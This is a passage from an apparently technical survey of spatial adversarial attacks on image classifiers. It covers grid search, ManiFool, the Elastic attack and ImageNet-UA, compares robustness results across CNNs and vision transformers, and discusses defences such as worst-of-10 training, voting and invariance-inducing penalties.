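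stAdv and ADef both use gradients to find warps that fool undefended networks almost every time. They search over thousands of directions, and a point that is a local maximum of the loss in some directions is rarely one in all of them. Rotations and translations have only three parameters, so a gradient-based search gets stuck much more easily.

The experiment is weaker evidence against gradient methods in general. The first-order attack used a fixed step size and a single start, compared with ten for worst-of-10. Restarts or a better step rule might have narrowed the gap. The results do show that a single PGD run is not enough to certify that a network resists rotations. On CIFAR-10, noise training cut spatial robustness from 63% to 33% when measured with the first-order attack, but only from 20% to 19% when measured with worst-of-10.

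### How many guesses an attacker needs

Random guessing and grid search don't require access to the network's weights. The attacker submits altered images and reads the network's outputs, and can choose all ten images of a worst-of-10 attack in advance.

If a fraction p of the transformations fool the network on a given image, ten independent random guesses include at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, which is 89% for p = 0.2 but under 10% for p = 0.01. On MNIST, only about a tenth of the correctly classified digits fail on a fifth or more of the grid, which explains why accuracy is still 73% after ten guesses but falls to 26% when all 775 transformations in the grid are tried.

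On CIFAR-10, failures are more common but unevenly spread across images. A random transformation fools the standard network on 39% of images. The network still classifies 20% of images correctly under all ten random draws, whereas it would do so for only 0.7% if every image had the same risk. Some images fail under almost any transformation in the range, while others fail only at a few combinations of rotation and translation.

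### Black borders and lost corners

Rotating a square image pushes its corners out of the frame and leaves empty triangles, which Engstrom and colleagues filled with black. The network might then misclassify the image because part of the object is missing. To test this, they trained new networks on images with a black margin wide enough to keep all the original content in view after any allowed transformation.

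With the margin, grid search still reduced accuracy from 91.81% to 6.55% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.60% to 15.38% on ImageNet. The ImageNet accuracy under attack was lower than without the margin, so lost content cannot be the main cause of that drop. Lost content does seem to matter for shifts on CIFAR-10, where accuracy under shifts alone was 83% with the margin and 66% without it.

How the gaps are filled also affects the result. The researchers tried both black and a mirror image of the picture, and networks trained with one filling did much worse when tested with the other. Training on a random mixture of the two roughly matched the better result in each case.

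### Is 30 degrees a small change?

A 30° rotation of a photograph is visible. The argument for setting the limit there is that rotation doesn't change the correct label, since a tilted dog is still a dog. This is a weaker standard than imperceptibility, which noise attacks usually claim to meet, so rotations are worth considering separately from shifts.

| Network | Shifts only | Rotations only | Both |
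|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 89.80% | 70.98% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, L∞-trained | 34.13% | 72.03% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 66.17% | 24.71% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, L∞-trained | 59.02% | 20.98% | 6.02% |
| ImageNet, standard | 60.42% | 44.98% | 31.42% |

The objection is partly right. Rotation causes most of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10, and the headline figure of 3% depends on it. But even without rotation, shifts of at most three pixels lower the same network's accuracy by 26 percentage points, and shifts of at most 24 pixels lower the ImageNet network's by 16.

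On MNIST the combination matters most. Shifts alone fool the standard network on 9.5% of test digits and rotations alone on 28.3%, so at most 37.8% of digits can be misclassified using only one of the two. The full grid, which combines them, fools the network on 73.3%. For at least 35% of the digits, therefore, no single shift or rotation on the grid fools the network, but some combination does.

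Choosing the transformation separately for each image also matters more than using a large one. In *Performance degradation of ImageNet trained models by simple image transformations* (2022), a large vision transformer loses about 5 points of accuracy when every test image is rotated by the same 25°, and about 1 point when every image is shifted by 15% of its width. A typical rotation does little harm on average, so the attacker's advantage comes from finding an angle at which the model misclassifies each particular image.

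### Noise training moves the weakness around

Training against L∞ noise lowered MNIST accuracy under grid search from 26% to 1%, though the network still had 98.65% accuracy on clean images. Accuracy under rotations alone barely changed, but accuracy under shifts of up to three pixels fell from 90% to 34%.

On CIFAR-10, noise training did not help much, but it also did not do the damage seen on MNIST. Accuracy under the grid search rose from 2.80% to 6.02%, and both figures are so close to zero that the difference has little practical meaning. Under shifts, the standard network still correctly classifies 71% of the images it originally got right, compared with 74% for the noise-trained network. Adding noise on top of a rotation lowers accuracy further, and the combined loss is roughly the sum of the two separate losses.

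### Measuring the smallest transformation that works

Two other measures avoid the argument over limits by measuring how far an image must be transformed before its label changes. According to Engstrom and colleagues, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) were the first to show, in *Manitest*, that small rotations and shifts fool networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Manitest measures distance along a path of gradually transformed images, adding up the small L2 changes and dividing the total by the L2 size of the original. A direct L2 comparison would not work, because moving a digit further adds nothing to the distance once it no longer overlaps its original position. The method searches a grid of transformations outward from the unaltered image, nearest first, and stops at the first one that changes the label. On MNIST, a small convolutional network scored 1.5 for combined shifts, rotations and changes of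 scale, against 0.6 for a linear classifier. On CIFAR-10, adding a third layer reduced the error only from 25.0% to 22.7% but raised the score strongly, so accuracy and invariance can improve at different rates. For images with an average score or below, the altered picture was hard to tell from the original.

Manitest becomes slow as the number of parameters grows. Kanbak, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2017), in *Geometric robustness of deep networks*, replaced its exhaustive search with gradient steps. Their method, ManiFool, converts the gradient into the nearest change that the allowed transformations can produce, applies it, and repeats until the label changes. It chooses a new length for each step and carries over some momentum from the previous one. With four parameters on MNIST, it took 3.1 seconds per image against 29.5 for Manitest, and its average distance was 1.26 against 1.25.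 With shifts alone the gap in distance was wider, 1.68 against 1.54. The paper compares the two methods only on MNIST, where the results suggest that a careful gradient search can work, at least without a fixed limit on the transformation. Engstrom and colleagues object that the loss has so many separate peaks that it is unclear how close ManiFool comes to the result of an exhaustive search. Using ManiFool on ImageNet, Kanbak and colleagues found that deeper networks within a family needed larger transformations. One extra epoch of training on ManiFool's examples raised a CIFAR-10 network's score from 1.13 to 1.78, compared with 1.55 for random transformations of similar size.

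### One pixel

Even a fixed shift, with no search, can change the label. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, moved 1,000 ImageNet pictures by one pixel and found that the top label changed up to 30% of the time. The highest rates came from pictures shrunk to about 100 pixels and placed on a black background, a format the networks were not trained on. With ordinary crops, the rate for three common network designs was between 5% and 14%.

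They trace the problem to subsampling. A convolution treats every position alike, but most networks then repeatedly discard every second value. If a detector responds only when an ear is exactly centred on it, and the network keeps only the even positions, it will miss an ear centred at an odd position. In one network the combined subsampling factor is 60, so only one shift in 3,600 (60 × 60) is certain to leave the result unchanged.

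Blurring before subsampling helps, but a later layer can undo the benefit. After blurring and subsampling, a row of seven values with a single 1 in the fourth place becomes (0, 4, 4, 0). If the 1 is in the third place, the row becomes (1, 6, 1, 0). Both results add up to 8, so the shift doesn't change the sum. But if the next layer discards every value below 5, the sums become 0 and 6. Networks with such blurring still changed their answer in about 15% of cases on the shrunken pictures.

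Random crops during training do not eliminate the problem either. Photographers tend to centre their subjects, and Azulay and Weiss found that networks learn to ignore shifts mainly for pictures composed that way. The rate of label changes approaches zero for images that closely resemble the training set, but it approaches 30% for unusual ones, even with ordinary crops. This is also a reason to distrust the 12-pixel gaps in the ImageNet grid.

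### Transformers and larger training sets

The networks in these early experiments were convolutional. A vision transformer instead cuts the picture into square patches and processes each as a unit, so a shift smaller than a patch changes the content of every patch. In *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification*, Bhojanapalli, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2021) tested both kinds of network on 1,000 ImageNet images. They used a finer grid of 9 × 9 × 31 = 2,511 candidates, with shifts of up to 16 pixels and rotations of up to 30°. Both kinds remained vulnerable. Transformers with 16-pixel patches did about as well as convolutional networks of similar size, and transformers with 32-pixel patches did worse.

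*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested 18 ImageNet classifiers with rotations of up to 20° and shifts and scale changes of up to 10%. Its search method, GeoRobust, needs no gradients. It tests the centre of the parameter range, divides the range into thirds, and keeps dividing the parts that look most promising. GeoRobust reduced one ResNet50's accuracy to 46%, the same as a large grid search, while randomly chosen transformations reduced it to 49%.

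| Classifier | Parameters | Unaltered images | After GeoRobust |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet34 | 22 million | 64.4% | 10.6% |
| ResNet50 | 26 million | 78.4% | 54.0% |
| ResNet101 | 45 million | 80.0% | 54.2% |
| ViT, 32-pixel patches | 88 million | 75.6% | 23.4% |
| ViT, 16-pixel patches | 86 million | 81.4% | 41.2% |
| Swin | 88 million | 80.2% | 34.6% |
| BEiT, large | 230 million | 85.6% | 65.6% |

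Wang and colleagues conclude that larger networks are more robust, but the trend is inconsistent. Swin, a transformer that compares patches within local windows, has more than three times as many parameters as ResNet50 and does far worse. It also came last of four designs in *InternImage* (2022), which measured how often predicted labels stayed the same under shifts of up to 64 pixels. Adversarial training made little difference. An Inception network kept 28.2% accuracy without it and 30.6% with it.

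Average-case tests show much smaller losses for the same kinds of network. *Improved Robustness of Vision Transformer via PreLayerNorm in Patch Embedding* (2021) reports only minor losses for transformers and convolutional networks under shifts of up to 16 pixels. In *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Soselia and colleagues (2023) found that random shifts of up to 15 pixels lowered the accuracy of Twins, another transformer, from 80.57% to 79.90%, while the worst of 30 such shifts lowered it to 62.40%. Their redesigned version aligns its patches to the image content and makes the same prediction after any circular shift, in which pixels that leave one side re-enter on the other.

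When a camera turns slightly, one strip of the scene leaves the frame and a new strip enters, unlike in a circular shift. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, imitated this by moving the crop within a larger picture. By moving it at most one pixel, an attacker could change the predicted label on 6.6% of images for DINOv2 and 14.6% for OpenCLIP, both trained on very large datasets. With a limit of nine pixels, about 4% of the image width, the figures were 16% and 35%. A convolutional network built to ignore circular shifts still changed its label on 2.7% of images at one pixel and 12% at nine.

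The same study reports that a one-pixel shift significantly changes the internal representation for about 40% of images. This figure may overstate the change, because the study checked whether the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same class stayed the same, and a tiny change can reorder pictures that are almost equally similar. Shifman and Weiss also offer a remedy that needs no retraining. Their method uses a fixed rule to score every possible smaller crop of the image and passes only the top-scoring one to the network. After a small shift, the same crop usually still scores highest, so the network receives identical pixels. For DINOv2, this reduced label changes after one-pixel shifts from 6.6% to 1.3%, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%.

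Rotation still alters the representations of recent models. *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* (2026) compared the features of original and rotated images in CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and the vision part of Qwen2.5-VL. Similarity fell in all four as the angle grew, most steeply in DINOv2. These measurements indicate sensitivity to rotation, but they can't be compared directly with robust accuracy from a grid search because a drop in similarity may not change the predicted label.

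## The Elastic attack and tests on unforeseen distortions

A grid search tests every network on the same 775 versions of an image. stAdv sets no limit on the size of its warps, so its success rates on two networks can be based on warps of different sizes. Kang and colleagues wanted to compare dozens of networks under a single flow-field attack, so they had to fix the size of the warp in advance.

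### A hard limit instead of a penalty

The Elastic attack adapts stAdv to photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. PGD adjusts the raw displacement field W within ±ε, and a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 3 pixels smooths W into the field V that warps the picture.

If the blur's weights sum to one, no part of the picture can move more than ε pixels horizontally or vertically. The blur also keeps adjacent displacements similar, because they average almost the same patch of W. Even for the most extreme W, their horizontal or vertical parts can differ by at most 0.27ε, which is twice the peak of a one-dimensional Gaussian of this width. This limit is about half a pixel at ε = 2 and just over one pixel at ε = 4. At ε = 4, two neighbouring pixels can therefore take their values from positions in reversed order, so the picture can begin to fold over itself.

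stAdv has a penalty in place of these limits, so an experiment with it measures how often the attack succeeds and leaves the amount of distortion open. With the Elastic attack, the experimenter chooses ε and measures the accuracy that remains.

That accuracy is an upper estimate. Kang and colleagues found elastic warps harder to optimise than most other distortions, so they used 30 PGD steps in training, compared with 10 for the other attacks, and 200 in testing. Even then, they were not confident that PGD came close to finding the worst warp. Their attacks were also targeted, pushing each image towards a single wrong class picked at random, although another might have been easier to reach.

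### One score from six budgets

An accuracy of 50% at ε = 8 is hard to interpret on its own, so Kang and colleagues compare it with the best accuracy that adversarial training achieved against the same attack at the same size, which they call the adversarial training accuracy (ATA). They measured ATA with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100, a subset containing every tenth ImageNet class.

| Elastic budget ε | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
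|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATA | 85.9% | 83.2% | 78.1% | 75.6% | 57.0% | 22.5% |

Their summary score, *Unforeseen Attack Robustness* (UAR), divides a network's accuracies by these values. For an attack A and a network M,

UAR(A, M) = 100 × [Acc(A, ε₁, M) + … + Acc(A, ε₆, M)] / [ATA(A, ε₁) + … + ATA(A, ε₆)].

A score of 100 means that the network does as well, on average, as networks trained specifically against A. The distortions are called "unforeseen" because they are meant to test defences whose designers did not train on them.

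Kang and colleagues chose the six budgets by doubling ε repeatedly, measuring the ATA each time, and keeping the six sizes whose ATAs best matched those of L∞ noise, which run from 84.6% down to 12.9%. A warp of 8 pixels can't be compared directly with a noise limit of 16/255, but the matching at least ensures that both attacks range from nearly harmless to very strong. They also released the ATA values with their code, so scoring a new network takes only six attack runs. On ImageNet-100, a run takes about one GPU-hour, while adversarial training takes 192 or more.

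A network trained on L2 noise looks safe against small elastic warps but fails against large ones, so testing at one budget is not enough. In an invented example, such a network scores 82%, 80%, 65%, 40%, 10% and 2% at the six budgets. Its UAR would be 96 using only the two smallest budgets, 15 using only the two largest, and 69 using all six. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) warn that too narrow a range can reverse the conclusion about whether a defence carries over. They demonstrated this by deliberately choosing unequal ranges, which made elastic warps look stronger than they did in the full results.

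Another weakness of the average is that small budgets dominate the sum, because ATAs are highest there. A network that matched the ATA at the four smallest elastic budgets and misclassified every image at the two largest would still score 80. The six separate accuracies are therefore more informative than the score.

On CIFAR-10 the ATA is 58.2% at ε = 1, close to the 57.0% at ε = 8 on ImageNet-100. These values of ε are similar fractions of the image width, 3.1% and 3.6%. The two datasets differ in too many other ways for the match to be strong evidence, but it suggests that a limit in pixels should be reported with the image size.

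### Networks trained on elastic warps

Training on stronger elastic warps raises the elastic score and lowers the noise score. A ResNet-50 trained at ε = 2 has a UAR of 68 against elastic warps and 37 against L∞ noise. At ε = 4 the scores are 81 and 36, and at ε = 8 they are 91 and 31. The noise score of 31 corresponds to an average accuracy of about 19% over the six noise budgets.

In the earlier paper, Kang and colleagues found the same conflict with four other attacks. Training on elastic warps of ε = 4 or more generally improved accuracy against warps of that size, but lowered it against L∞, L2 and L1 noise and against an attack on JPEG compression coefficients. The poor transfer is therefore unlikely to come from an unlucky choice of budget. No network trained jointly on L∞ noise and elastic warps scored as well against warps as those trained on warps alone, so joint training did not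 remove the conflict.

Kang and colleagues compared UAR scores across their hardened networks and found that scores against the different Lp attacks were correlated with one another but had little correlation with elastic scores. Testing a defence on L∞, L2 and L1 noise is therefore largely redundant, while adding an elastic test provides new information.

### The Elastic column of ImageNet-UA

In a 2023 version of the same paper, Kang and colleagues replaced UAR with ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that uses all 1,000 ImageNet classes. It has eight core attacks, and Elastic is the only one they did not design from scratch. The others use PGD to optimise distortions such as snowflakes, coloured polygons and wood-grain rings. The headline score, UA2, is a network's average accuracy over the eight attacks at medium strength, and there are separate scores for low and high strengths. Unlike UAR, none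 of these scores is divided by an ATA.

The new score is simpler but provides less of the earlier safeguard, because each headline figure now depends on one budget per attack. The medium Elastic budget is 0.25, which the paper lists as an L2 limit. In 2019 the limit applied to the largest component of W, so a budget of 0.25 allows different warps in the two versions.

In a study with four human raters per image, the majority chose the right label for 92.0% of the elastic images and 95.4% of the unaltered ones, and raters marked only 2.0% of the elastic images as too corrupted or ambiguous. No network in the benchmark's main table comes near the raters' accuracy on elastic images. The last column below gives accuracy under Elastic divided by accuracy on unaltered images.

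| Network | Adversarial training | Unaltered | L∞ noise, 4/255 | Elastic | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 76.1% | 0.0% | 4.4% | 6% |
| ResNet-50 with CutMix | none | 78.6% | 0.5% | 17.9% | 23% |
| ResNet-50 | L∞, 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 11.8% | 22% |
| ResNet-50 | L2, 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 11.9% | 21% |
| ConvNeXt-base | L∞, 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 23.8% | 31% |
| ViT-base | L∞, 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 26.3% | 34% |
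| Swin-base | none | 85.3% | 0.0% | 31.4% | 37% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | none | 87.3% | 0.0% | 39.1% | 45% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-huge | none | 86.3% | 0.0% | 42.5% | 49% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | none | 86.1% | 15.3% | 42.6% | 49% |

ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional design. CutMix is a training method that pastes a rectangle from one picture into another and mixes the two labels in proportion.

Research on warps often starts from the claim that they break networks hardened against noise. The table partly supports this, since the noise-trained ConvNeXt-base keeps 58.0% accuracy under L∞ noise but 23.8% under elastic warps. Noise training did not create the weakness, however, because the undefended ResNet-50 does far worse under elastic warps than its hardened versions. Noise training nearly tripled ResNet-50's elastic accuracy, from 4.4% to 11.8%, but lowered its accuracy on unaltered images by 22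 points.

The four networks with the highest elastic scores had no adversarial training, and three of them have zero accuracy under L∞ noise. In this table, resistance to noise is neither necessary nor sufficient for resistance to elastic warps.

CutMix provides the cleanest comparison because it does not change the architecture. Without adversarial training, it raised ResNet-50's accuracy under Elastic to 17.9%, 1.5 times what L∞ training achieved, and raised accuracy on unaltered images by 2.5 points. It achieved almost nothing under L∞ noise. CutMix may help by forcing a network to recognise an object from whichever part is visible, so that distorting a few edges does less harm, but the benchmark does not test this explanation.

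The choice of noise norm makes almost no difference under Elastic, where the L2-trained network scores 11.9% and the L∞-trained network 11.8%. Kang and colleagues recommend L2 over L∞ training because its average score, UA2, is higher, 13.9% against 10.0%. That gap comes from the JPEG attack, where L2 training scores 39.7% and L∞ training 6.9%. Without JPEG, the L∞-trained network's average would be very slightly higher. In the group's first paper, however, L2 training gave higher accuracy than L∞ training against elastic warps too.

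### Size, data and clean accuracy

The table does not establish that adversarial training is useless against warps on large networks, because the networks differ in size, design, training data and accuracy on unaltered images, and Kang and colleagues chose most of them because they scored well. The table also has no undefended ConvNeXt-base, so it can't show whether L∞ training helped or hurt that network under Elastic. L∞ training did help on average across all eight attacks, where a standard ConvNeXt of the same size scores 9.7% and the L∞-trained one scores 22.3%.

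Accuracy on unaltered images explains part of the pattern, because a network that starts at 54.5% cannot score higher under attack. The ratio in the last column partly corrects for this. By this measure, the L∞-trained ResNet-50 matches the CutMix version, and the gap between noise-trained ConvNeXt-base and undefended Swin-base shrinks from 7.6 points to about 6. But the ratio still ranges from 6% for the plain ResNet-50 to 49% for the two best networks, so starting accuracy doesn't explain all of the differences.

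Size and pretraining both seem to matter. Kang and colleagues compared two generations of ConvNeXt at equal size. The second adds self-supervised pretraining, in which a network first learns from pictures without labels, and a new normalisation layer. It has the higher UA2 at each size:

| Parameters | First generation | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| 28 million | 5.1% | 9.8% |
| 89 million | 9.7% | 14.9% |
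| 198 million | 10.6% | 19.1% |

These figures are averages over eight attacks, but accuracy under the Elastic attack also rose with size within the second generation. Since pretraining and the normalisation layer changed together, the comparison cannot separate their effects.

More training data does not reliably improve robustness. ConvNeXt-V2-large was trained on a much larger version of ImageNet as well as the usual one, and it has the highest accuracy in the table on unaltered images. But the bigger ConvNeXt-V2-huge, trained only on the usual version, scores higher under Elastic, 42.5% to 39.1%. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared networks trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images, and DINOv2, trained on 142 million, did better than some trained on far more. That study used black-box attacks rather than the ImageNet-UA ones, so it supports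 the general point about data but adds no elastic scores.

DINOv2's 42.6% accuracy under Elastic may be too high because it comes from plain PGD, which underestimated the model's vulnerability to noise. Under PGD noise, DINOv2's accuracy hardly depends on the budget: 16.7% at 2/255, 15.3% at 4/255 and 14.4% at 8/255. The L∞-trained ResNet-50 falls from 46.8% to 23.9% over the same range, as expected when the budget quadruples. A nearly flat curve usually means that PGD is failing to find perturbations that exist. Kang and colleagues confirmed this with stronger attacks from AutoAttack, a standard test suite for Lp noise, which reduced DINOv2's accuracy to 0.0% at all three budgets.

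ConvNeXt-V2-huge scores almost the same under Elastic, and PGD noise easily reduces its score to zero. This doesn't prove that PGD finds the worst warps for this model, but it removes the specific warning sign. The finding that some undefended networks resist these warps better than smaller hardened ones does not depend on DINOv2.

### Smoothed warps and free flow fields

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* reports more recent elastic scores on CIFAR-10. All its networks have the same wide ResNet design, so size can't explain differences in their results. It tests them on the benchmark's medium elastic warps and on a version of stAdv with a fixed bound. Some were also trained with an added penalty on how much their outputs change when random noise alters the image.

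| Training | Unaltered | Elastic | stAdv |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 noise | 91.08% | 45.13% | 0.79% |
| L2 noise with penalty | 88.34% | 46.83% | 26.22% |
| L∞ noise | 85.53% | 51.00% | 6.34% |
| L∞ noise with penalty | 78.04% | 49.21% | 42.25% |

Both noise-trained networks classify about half the images correctly under elastic warps and almost none under free flow fields. There is no undefended network for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the elastic accuracy is due to the noise training. Adding the penalty raised the L∞-trained network's accuracy under stAdv by 36 points but barely changed its accuracy under elastic warps. A second network trained the same way on L∞ noise, without the penalty, scored 14.87% under stAdv, so differences of several points mean little here, but a 36-point gain is too large to dismiss.

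The blur is a likely reason. A free flow field can send neighbouring pixels in opposite directions, which on a 32-pixel image scrambles fine detail much as noise does, so a penalty on sensitivity to random noise might well help. The Elastic attack has to move whole patches together, which the penalty does not address.

Testing attacks separately also overstates a defence's robustness. When the attacker can choose the best of twelve attacks for each image, including these two, accuracy falls to 0.10% for the L2-trained network and 1.31% for the L∞-trained one. The penalty raises these figures only to 6.23% and 8.36%.

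### Random and optimised elastic warps

Elastic warps can also occur without an attacker, and researchers use random ones to imitate ordinary image damage, including in tests of models that take both images and text. Most of the accuracy loss in the Elastic attack comes from optimising the warp. On 1,000 ImageNet images, Kang and colleagues found that a ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 75.2% to 62.8% under random elastic warps and to 22.2% under optimised ones.

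The 22.2% is hard to reconcile with the 4.4% in the benchmark's main table, and the paper does not explain the difference. The random versions of the eight attacks give about the same average accuracy in both parts of the paper, 56.4% and 55.2%, which suggests that the smaller test used a weaker search rather than a smaller budget. With either figure, the optimised attacks reduce accuracy far more than the random ones.

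The attack also has to be optimised on the network it targets. Warps optimised on the ResNet-50 left a small ConvNeXt-V2 with 69.0% accuracy, much closer to the 75.2% under random warps than to the 23.2% under a direct PGD attack.

Ten random guesses work better than 200 gradient steps for attacks using rotations and translations, but gradients work better when there are many thousands of variables. Averaged over ImageNet-UA attacks, accuracy was 74.1% after a random search with 1,000 tries per image and 7.2% after a gradient search. Random tries can cover three parameters fairly well, but they almost never line up thousands of displacements in a harmful direction.

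Kang and colleagues tested whether training against optimised warps helps classifiers handle random ones. They used ImageNet-C, a collection of ImageNet pictures with ordinary damage such as blur, fog and random elastic distortion, each at five levels of severity, and kept to the same 100 classes as in their other 2019 experiments. Adversarial training on small distortions generally improved average accuracy on the damaged pictures. But accuracy on random elastic distortion began to fall as the elastic warps used in training became large.

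Their explanation is that random distortion is much easier than optimised distortion. Strong adversarial training lowers accuracy on all pictures, including unaltered ones, but protects against warps that a random process almost never produces. On randomly distorted pictures, the training therefore lowers accuracy more than the protection raises it.

The 2023 results for noise training fit this account, although they are averages over all eight attacks, not results for Elastic alone. Under random attacks, the standard ResNet-50's accuracy drops 21 points, from 76.1% to 55.2%. The L∞-trained version drops only 14 points, from 54.5% to 40.6%, but still finishes 15 points behind because it started much lower. When PGD optimises the attacks, the L∞-trained version does better, with 10.0% accuracy compared with 1.6% for the standard one.

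## Training networks to withstand rotations and translations

The simplest defence against rotations and translations is to train on them. Random augmentation turns and shifts every training image by a random amount at each step, within the attacker's limits. Engstrom and colleagues found this almost sufficient on MNIST, where it raised accuracy under their 775-point grid search from 26% to 96%. Accuracy rose from 3% to 58.90% on CIFAR-10, but only from 31.42% to 32.90% on ImageNet.

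### Training on the worst of ten

The augmented CIFAR-10 network classified 91% of images correctly after one random transformation. Yet for 31% of the test images, it classified the unaltered picture correctly but misclassified at least one transformed version on the grid. Random augmentation minimises the average loss over all transformations, while an attacker looks for the transformation with the highest loss. If only 1% of the allowed transformations fool the network on a given picture, training will include one of them about once in 100 passes over the data.

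Worst-of-10 training draws ten random transformations of each image, runs the network on all ten, and trains only on the one with the highest loss. In the example, a harmful transformation now turns up in nearly one pass in ten. This is adversarial training with ten random guesses in place of PGD. Each image needs ten forward passes and one backward pass, while ordinary training needs one of each. If both kinds of pass take equally long, that is 5.5 times as much computation, and Engstrom and colleagues put the overall figure at roughly six times that of standard training. A full grid search at every step would multiply the computation by hundreds.

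| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, grid | ImageNet, unaltered | ImageNet, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.62% | 2.80% | 75.96% | 31.42% |
| Random augmentation | 90.02% | 58.90% | 65.96% | 32.90% |
| Worst-of-10 | 91.34% | 69.17% | 76.14% | 52.76% |
| Worst-of-10, wider range | 91.00% | 71.15% | 74.64% | 50.23% |

The wider range in the last row allows rotations of up to 40° and translations of up to about 13% of the image size. It helped on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet.

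On ImageNet, worst-of-10 training did not reduce clean accuracy, but random augmentation reduced it by ten points. This is surprising because both methods train on transformed images, and worst-of-10 picks the harder ones. The randomly augmented network was also less accurate than the standard one under shifts alone (45.72% against 60.42%). Its accuracy nearly matches the 45.17% of a network trained without the usual random crops, so the augmentation may have replaced the crops in that run. If so, the ImageNet gap between random augmentation and worst-of-10 overstates the benefit of training on the worst transformation. This would not affect the comparison between worst-of-10 and standard training, where accuracy rose from 44.98% to 61.06% under rotations but by less than a point under shifts alone.

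### Voting over random copies

Engstrom and colleagues also had the trained network classify several copies of an image, each randomly rotated by up to 15° and shifted by up to 5% of the image size, and output the most common label. An attacker who finds one angle that fools the network gains less from it, because most of the copies are at other angles. Voting raised the grid accuracy of the best CIFAR-10 network from 71.15% to 81.52%, and that of the best ImageNet network from 52.76% to 56.45%. Clean accuracy rose by 2.4 points on CIFAR-10 and fell by 1.2 on ImageNet.

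Voting over transformed copies only works for a network that already classifies images correctly under most small transformations. With standard training, voting lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92.62% to 80.37%, and on MNIST it made the grid attack more successful. The copies can also fall outside the attacker's range, since a picture the attacker has rotated by 30° may end up at 45°. That may be why voting added ten points for the CIFAR-10 network trained on the wider range and eight for the one trained on the narrower range. Each prediction also requires one run of the network per copy.

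### Penalising a change of answer

Worst-of-10 training rewards the right label on a transformed image, but it never compares the network's answer with the one it gives on the original. Suppose a network gives "dog" a probability of 95% for an upright picture and 55% after a 20° turn. Both answers are correct, but the second is close to flipping. Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019), in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*, add a penalty on the difference. Their training minimises the average over the data of

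ℓ(f(x′), y) + λ · R(f, x), where R(f, x) = max over x′ in G(x) of D( f(x′), f(x) ).

Here f(x) is the network's output, ℓ is the loss on the correct label y, and G(x) contains the allowed transformed versions of x. D is either the squared L2 distance between two outputs or their KL divergence, which measures how far one list of label probabilities is from another. λ sets the weight on consistency. In a variant, the first term uses the original image instead of the transformed one. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case of this variant in which λ = 1 and R is the rise in loss from x to the worst x′, since the two terms then add up to the worst-case loss.

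Yang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, with the same 775-point grid.

| Training | CIFAR-10, unaltered | CIFAR-10, grid | SVHN, unaltered | SVHN, grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.11% | 9.52% | 95.48% | 18.85% |
| Random augmentation | 89.93% | 58.29% | 93.97% | 82.60% |
| Random, KL penalty | 89.33% | 73.50% | 96.16% | 90.69% |
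| Worst-of-10 | 91.76% | 71.17% | 96.03% | 90.35% |
| Worst-of-10, KL penalty | 90.41% | 77.47% | 96.13% | 92.71% |

Adding the penalty to worst-of-10 training removed about a fifth of the remaining errors on both datasets. The penalty helped random augmentation even more. With it, random augmentation outperformed worst-of-10 training without it, while using one transformed copy per image instead of ten. In one version of the method, going from ten tries to twenty only raised CIFAR-10 grid accuracy from 77.34% to 77.52%.

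The highest CIFAR-10 figure, 78.93%, came from a network trained on transformations found with five PGD steps. PGD was still a poor test, since a network trained with it but without the penalty kept 89.87% accuracy under PGD but only 69.74% under the grid. A search that misses the worst transformation can evidently still produce useful training examples, perhaps because training repeats it thousands of times from different starting points.

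These numbers are slightly inflated for two reasons. Yang and colleagues chose λ using grid accuracy on the test images, although the penalised networks beat the others over a wide range of λ. Testing on a finer grid of 7,500 transformations also lowered accuracy, from 75.89% to 74.58% for one penalised network and from 70.35% to 68.28% for an unpenalised one. The best form of the penalty is less certain. KL divergence generally did better in these experiments, but *Toward Learning Robust and Invariant Representations with Alignment Regularization and Data Augmentation* (2022) favours the squared L2 distance, based on synthetic experiments.

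### Does spatial robustness have to cost clean accuracy?

On SVHN the penalised networks were more accurate than the standard one even on unaltered images. Yang and colleagues prove that this is possible in principle. Suppose every image belongs to exactly one set, which consists of its slightly rotated and shifted versions. Their first theorem states that a classifier with the lowest possible worst-case loss gives the same output for every image in a set. If its outputs differed, the worst one would determine the loss, and replacing them all with the best one would lower it. Their second theorem adds the assumption that the correct label does not depend on which version of the image appears. The rotation and shift then carry no information about the label, so ignoring them does not reduce accuracy, and the most robust classifier is also the most accurate.

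The argument fails for L∞ noise because noise balls overlap. One image can share part of its ball with a second, and the second with a third, until the chain reaches an image of another class. A classifier whose output is constant within each ball would then have to give both classes the same output.

If rotations are limited to 30°, the set of pictures reachable from an upright picture overlaps with the set reachable from the same picture tilted by 20°, but the two sets are not identical. Yang and colleagues avoid this partial overlap by defining each set as the versions of a picture that occur in the data, and letting the training search cover a wider range. They also assume unlimited data, a network that can represent any invariant function, and rotations that lose no information, although real rotations cut off corners and blur the picture.

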